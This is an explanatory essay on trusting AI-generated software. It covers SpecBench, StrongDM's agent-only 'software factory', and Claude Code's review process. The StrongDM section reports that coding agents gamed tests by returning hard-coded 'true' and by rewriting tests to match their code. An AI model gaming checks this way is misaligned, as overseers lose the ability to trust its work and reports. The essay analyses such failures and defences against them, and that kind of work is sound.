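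The last question is easy to overlook. Suppose Maria bought a present last year without an account and gave her email address. One version of the program shows her that order as soon as she registers with the same email address. Another shows it only after she clicks a link the shop emails her, and a third never shows it. Maria would like the first version best, but it lets anyone who knows her email address register with it and see what she bought and where she lives.

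All three versions pass the obvious test, which creates an account, places an order, logs in and checks that the order appears. A test could tell them apart only if somebody thought to check what happens when a stranger registers with Maria's address.

A compiler also makes thousands of choices, but only among programs that behave as the source code specifies. Keles calls a request in English "functionally underspecified by default", which leaves the model to fill in edge cases, error messages, security and much else. Keles grants that people have always written vague requirements, but a programmer who builds the login page by hand eventually has to write the line that fetches the orders and decide which ones to fetch. Someone who asks an AI for the page can get a working program without realizing there was a decision to make.

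### Would a repeatable model be enough?

Trail of Bits argues that compilers differ from language models because they are deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, and because they guarantee that translation preserves the program's meaning. A model asked twice to "add error handling" to a function may catch errors the first time and check the inputs the second.

The essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem* separates these two properties with a thought experiment about a compiler that chooses registers at random. Registers are a processor's small set of storage places, and a compiler has to choose one for each value. The random compiler would produce different machine code every time, but every version would do what the source code specifies, so it would be as useful as an ordinary compiler.

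Users can also easily make a language model more or less repeatable, because many providers let them turn the randomness off. The essay includes a short script that does this, and the model returns the same one-sentence story about a broken robot on every run. This repeatability gives no one more reason to trust the model's code, because if it generated the version of the login page that exposes Maria's order, it would generate that version every time.

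According to the essay, the important difference is that prompts lack the semantics that programming languages have. Java's specification is 892 pages long, and if a Java program behaves differently from what it prescribes, Java's tools have a bug that someone can fix. A prompt asking for "a login page" has no comparable specification of what the page must do.

This is the better argument, and Trail of Bits' own example supports it. All three models that translated its C function wrote `n + 1`, but the translation was still doubtful because nobody had told them what the author wanted.

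The specifications and tests that Haldar recommends protect against randomness, but somebody still has to decide how to handle Maria's old order before anyone can write the test.

Determinism helps with tasks such as reproducing a fault. But a team that keeps only its English request and regenerates the program also needs small changes to the request to make only small changes to the program, and a deterministic model doesn't guarantee this. If someone changes "past orders" to "previous orders", the model might switch to a different rule for orders placed without an account, and then use that rule every time it regenerates the program.

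*Nondeterminism's not the problem* also considers giving prompts a semantics, but objects that prompts would then start to look like a programming language and people would be back to writing code. That seems too pessimistic for the login page, because the shop's owner could settle all six questions in half a page of English, much less than the length of the program. Knowing which questions to settle is harder. A model can help by listing the choices it made, though it may omit some that it didn't identify as choices.

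### Programs that change what people want

Even a complete description may not stay complete. In a 1980 paper, Meir Lehman sorted programs into three classes, which Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) illustrates with examples:

- **S-programs** have a specification that completely defines what they do. One example places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.
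- **P-programs** approximate the solution to a real problem. The rules of chess are exact, and in theory a program could choose its move by working through every possible continuation. There are far too many, so it takes shortcuts, and people judge it by how well it plays.
- **E-programs** carry out a human activity, such as trading shares or managing stock, and become part of the world they serve.

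The sorting routines and multiplication schemes were S-programs, and a compiler is mostly one too. The refund program is an E-program. Suppose it pays within a minute, and customers notice how easy returns have become. Some start ordering three sizes of everything and sending two back, so the shop now wants to limit refunds. The program has no bug and still passes every test, but the old policy no longer suits the shop because fast refunds changed how customers behave.

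Lehman concluded that a proof is less valuable for E-programs, which can be "formally correct but useless" or can break their specification and still serve people well. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a review of Lehman's paper of the same name, also describes his laws of how software ages. The first two say that P-programs and E-programs become steadily less useful unless they keep changing, and that each change makes them more complicated unless someone works to simplify them. A commenter on the review objects that Lehman had very little data and kept rewording his laws. That is a good reason to doubt the more statistical laws, but anyone who has used an app for a few years will probably recognize the first two.

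In the same paper, Lehman suggested that an E-program could always be divided into smaller parts until each part was an S-program. The function that decides whether a return is late, for example, needs only two dates and a limit, so a team can test it thoroughly. When the shop changes its policy, some of these parts get a new specification and new tests. But correct parts can still fail to work together.

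### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Zhao and colleagues measured this with SpecBench, the benchmark they also used on Claude's C compiler. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a whole program. The programs range from a reader for a simple data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a full description and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. Hidden tests then check the features in combination, but require nothing beyond the description.

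One task is to build a database that answers queries like this:

```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10
```

This query lists every department with more than ten employees. `JOIN` matches each employee to a department, `GROUP BY` groups the matches by department name, and `HAVING` drops the small departments. One agent wrote separate code for each operation, but its `GROUP BY` code couldn't find columns that came from a `JOIN`, so queries that used both failed. The agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

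Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), because some small programs had features that were hard to combine and some large ones divided neatly into parts.

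The number of feature combinations explains much of this. A program with 20 features has 190 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 200 features has 19,900. Tests that check features one at a time therefore cover a smaller share of what can go wrong as a program grows.

The benchmark's design probably exaggerates the trend, because its large programs had far fewer visible tests per line. The small programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about one test per 100 lines. The large ones averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or about one per 840 lines. A team that wrote more tests as its program grew might do better, although harder visible tests helped with the database and made matters worse for the C compiler.

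SpecBench also tested agents that kept working on the same code. In one setup an agent revised a single program over and over, and in others a search program chose which version to continue from. More rounds did not reliably close the gap, and in several setups the worst gaps grew. Zhao and colleagues think the agents kept adding fixes for particular features without improving the structure the features shared. Carlini similarly found that new features in Claude's C compiler frequently broke old ones. Both projects used models from around the start of 2026. Today's models would probably do better, since stronger models had smaller gaps.

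### What programmers know that the code does not record

A person who extends a program needs to know how its parts fit together. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that this knowledge, which Naur called the programmers' theory of the program, is the main product of programming, and that the code is secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written the way it is. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does.

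In one of Naur's cases, team A had written a good compiler, and team B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. B had the full source code, detailed notes and A's advice. When B submitted its plans, A saw at once that several of them ignored the compiler's structure, which the notes discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined it. A suggested simple ways to make the same extensions within the structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. Ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

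Naur points out that a change can usually be made in many ways that all produce correct behaviour. B's patches would have passed tests as easily as A's alternatives, and the difference would have appeared later, when somebody wanted to make the next change.

Naur thought a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people still use it. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone, and that a new team should normally throw away the old code and start again.

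On Naur's view, a program that no person has ever read was never alive, unless an AI can hold its theory. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that, according to its team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. This is less new than it sounds, since Naur mentions a system with 500 programmers, and surely none of them knew all of it. He wanted the team as a whole to understand the program, which is possible even if each member knows only a part.

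Recent experience also counts against Naur's strongest claim. Codex made 11 successful repairs to Claude's C compiler without advice from anyone who had worked on it, so the code alone can be enough for small repairs. Carlini's trouble adding features fits Naur's view better.

His advice to start again is also much easier to follow when an agent can write the new version in a day. But a program that people have used for years contains decisions that nobody wrote down anywhere else. If only the code records that the login page waits for Maria to click the link, a new version might drop that rule without anyone noticing.

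### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM has gone further than most companies in giving up reading code. In July 2025, three of its staff formed a team to build software without writing any code by hand. McCarthy (2026) set out the team's rules in February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, which says that people must neither write nor review code. The software helps companies manage which employees can use which online services. Willison (2026) remarks in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that security software is the last thing one would expect people to build this way.

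According to McCarthy, the team didn't get very far until it added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. If a test checks only that a function answers "true", an agent can write a function that does nothing else:

```
return true
```

An agent can also rewrite the test to match its code. So the team replaced ordinary tests with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. For example, a new employee asks for access to the sales folder, her manager agrees, and she can then open it. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the code, where the coding agents can't see them.

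Many of the team's products contain AI themselves, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time and a simple pass or fail doesn't suit them. An AI judge looks at many runs, and the team calculates

**satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed.**

The software has to work with services that other companies run, such as Slack for messages and Okta for logins. Those services limit how often customers can use them, and testing a failure on a live one could be dangerous. StrongDM therefore had agents build working imitations of six services, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour. As Willison understood it, the agents worked mainly from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, added that the agents had to make each one fully compatible with the popular libraries for connecting to the real service.

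This is a serious answer to the problem of agents gaming their tests. Using existing libraries is especially sensible, because a library that works with the real Slack will probably fail with an imitation based on a misreading of the documentation. But the product and the imitation could share a mistake about features the libraries may never use. Suppose the documentation implies that removing an employee takes effect immediately, when on the real service it takes ten minutes. Every scenario would pass because the imitation removes people immediately, but on the real service a dismissed employee would have ten minutes to copy files.

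The scenarios also lose some of their value if their results guide the agents, as McCarthy's description suggests they do. An agent can learn from being told that it failed a scenario, even if it never sees the scenario itself. Gallego's formula for GPU kernels also applies here, so the team needs more scenarios as the agents get more rounds of feedback.

Average satisfaction is also a poor measure of security. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs would satisfy the user, satisfaction is 99.9%. That may be fine if the other ten were slow, but it is a disaster if they gave the wrong people access to the payroll folder. Satisfaction can also miss a security failure, because the new employee might be happy to get access to everything. StrongDM can write scenarios in which someone asks for access and should be refused, but only for the cases it thinks of.

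McCarthy's account gives no figures for defects, so the public evidence is mostly what others saw. Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team began, and saw working demonstrations of its coding agent, the imitated services and many simulated users. That is fast work for three people, but demonstrations can't show how often the software wrongly grants access.

McCarthy also suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Willison estimates this at about $20,000 a month and says the method would interest him far less at that price.

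Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If the program gives the wrong person access to the payroll folder, no reviewer will have approved the code responsible. The company could still be held accountable for its scenarios, but a court would have to decide whether they were good enough.

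### Claude Code and the people who still approve changes

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described five steps of AI adoption. On the first step, a team keeps AI away from anything that matters. On the second, a person works with one agent and still makes every decision. On the third, the person runs five to ten agents at once. Cherny himself is well past the third step. Fortune (2026) reports that by June he had not written a line of code by hand for eight months, and that he managed hundreds of agents on some days and tens of thousands on others.

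An experiment Cherny ran that summer gives some idea of quality, which those figures don't measure. *388个PR全部AI操刀，180个已合并！* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes how Claude took over routine maintenance of Anthropic's own apps. Over a few weeks, Claude opened 388 pull requests, and people merged 180 (46%). Some of the others may still have been pending, so 46% isn't a success rate.

None of Claude's eleven kinds of task involved building anything new. In one, it opened an app in a simulator and tapped around until the app crashed, then found the cause and proposed a fix, with steps to reproduce the crash. Cherny required it to run the real app, not a stand-in.

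Another task was deleting unused code. If Claude could establish from the code alone that a piece would never run, it deleted the piece. If it only suspected this, it added a line to record any use, waited a day, and deleted the piece if there had been none. A day is long enough for most features but too short for code that prepares the shop's tax summary every January, which is one reason to have someone who knows about the tax summary approve the deletion.

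People also still approve changes to Claude Code, although they read less of the code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't lead to more incidents or more changes being undone later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automatic checks and AI reviews, with human approval that depends on the risk of the change. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

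Osmani reports that engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as wrong. Since the company introduced the reviewer, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. These results are good, but they cover only the faults the reviewer reported. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious faults could also have very few findings marked as wrong.

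Osmani leaves it to the person responsible for each change to judge whether it touches a sensitive part of the system and whether the tools are good enough to check it. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani adds that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application face different problems. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) advises giving agents less freedom where a team wants to limit risk and keep changes reversible, and more where the task is explicit.

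Under this rule, a person would carefully read the code for the login page, because it protects customers' data, but not a change to the colour of its button. The rule depends on the owner recognising which changes need careful reading. A pull request called "show all past orders" sounds harmless but could expose Maria's orders.

### The case against reading

People who want to stop reading the code argue, with good reason, that human review is not very effective and can't keep up with AI-generated code. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the tests.

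Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph. Suppose a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour and can concentrate for four hours a day. A team of five can then read 6,000 lines a day if they do nothing else. If their agents produce 50,000 lines a day, they can read 12% carefully or skim all of it.

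Reading AI-written code is also harder than it seems. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or their change won't work. But when an AI wrote the change and it has already passed the tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding the code, and nothing will reveal this.

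People are bad at noticing when they don't understand something. In one study that Spinellis cites, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers. People also tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and a language model's mistakes are hard to spot because even its wrong code looks plausible. The research Spinellis draws on gives good reason to expect that reviewers miss a lot of faults, though it doesn't measure how many, because it isn't about reading code.

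Spinellis concludes that reviewers should be even more vigilant. Staying that vigilant all day is hard, and the same evidence could equally support spending the team's time on better tests.

A team that tries this can track how often it reverts changes, as the Claude Code team does. Suppose a firm doubles its output with AI, so its reviewers have half as long for each change, and the share of changes it later reverts stays the same.

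If reviewers had been catching many serious faults and then became too busy to catch them, we would expect a larger share of changes to be reverted. But even if the share stays at 2%, doubling the number of changes from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number of reverts from 200 to 400. Reverts also count only the faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Nobody would revert the login page for exposing Maria's order until someone found out, and nobody reverts a change for making the program slightly harder to extend. The Claude Code team also measures reverts and incidents, so it could miss the same faults.

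### Tests written by the AI

If people read less of the code and rely more on tests, it matters who writes the tests. Often the AI that wrote the code also writes the tests, and it can make the same mistake in both.

Suppose the shop wants to refund returns "within 30 days". The shop means 30 days from delivery, but the AI assumes 30 days from the order:

```
def full_refund(order_date, delivery_date, return_date):
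    return (return_date - order_date).days <= 30
```

The AI then writes two tests. A customer who orders on 1 March and returns the goods on 20 March should get a full refund, and one who returns them on 5 April should not. Both tests pass. But if the goods arrived on 8 March, a return on 5 April is only 28 days after delivery, and the shop has refused a refund it owed.

Programmers normally check that a test does something by watching it fail. They run it before they write the code, or break the code on purpose and run it again. If someone changes the 30 to 10, the test for 20 March fails, so it does check the time limit. This method is good at exposing tests that would pass whatever the code did, which Claude also looked for in Cherny's experiment. The method can't expose the mistake about delivery, because the code and the tests follow the same wrong rule.

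A second AI might catch the mistake if it wrote tests from the original request without seeing the code. But it might misread "within 30 days" in the same way, since the wording of the request caused the first AI's mistake.

The shop's owner, on the other hand, could find the mistake without reading any code if the AI showed her its test cases in plain English: "Ordered 1 March, delivered 8 March, returned 5 April: no refund." She knows her own policy and would see that this is wrong. But the case has to include the delivery date, which the AI's own tests left out because it had interpreted the request in a way that made the date irrelevant.
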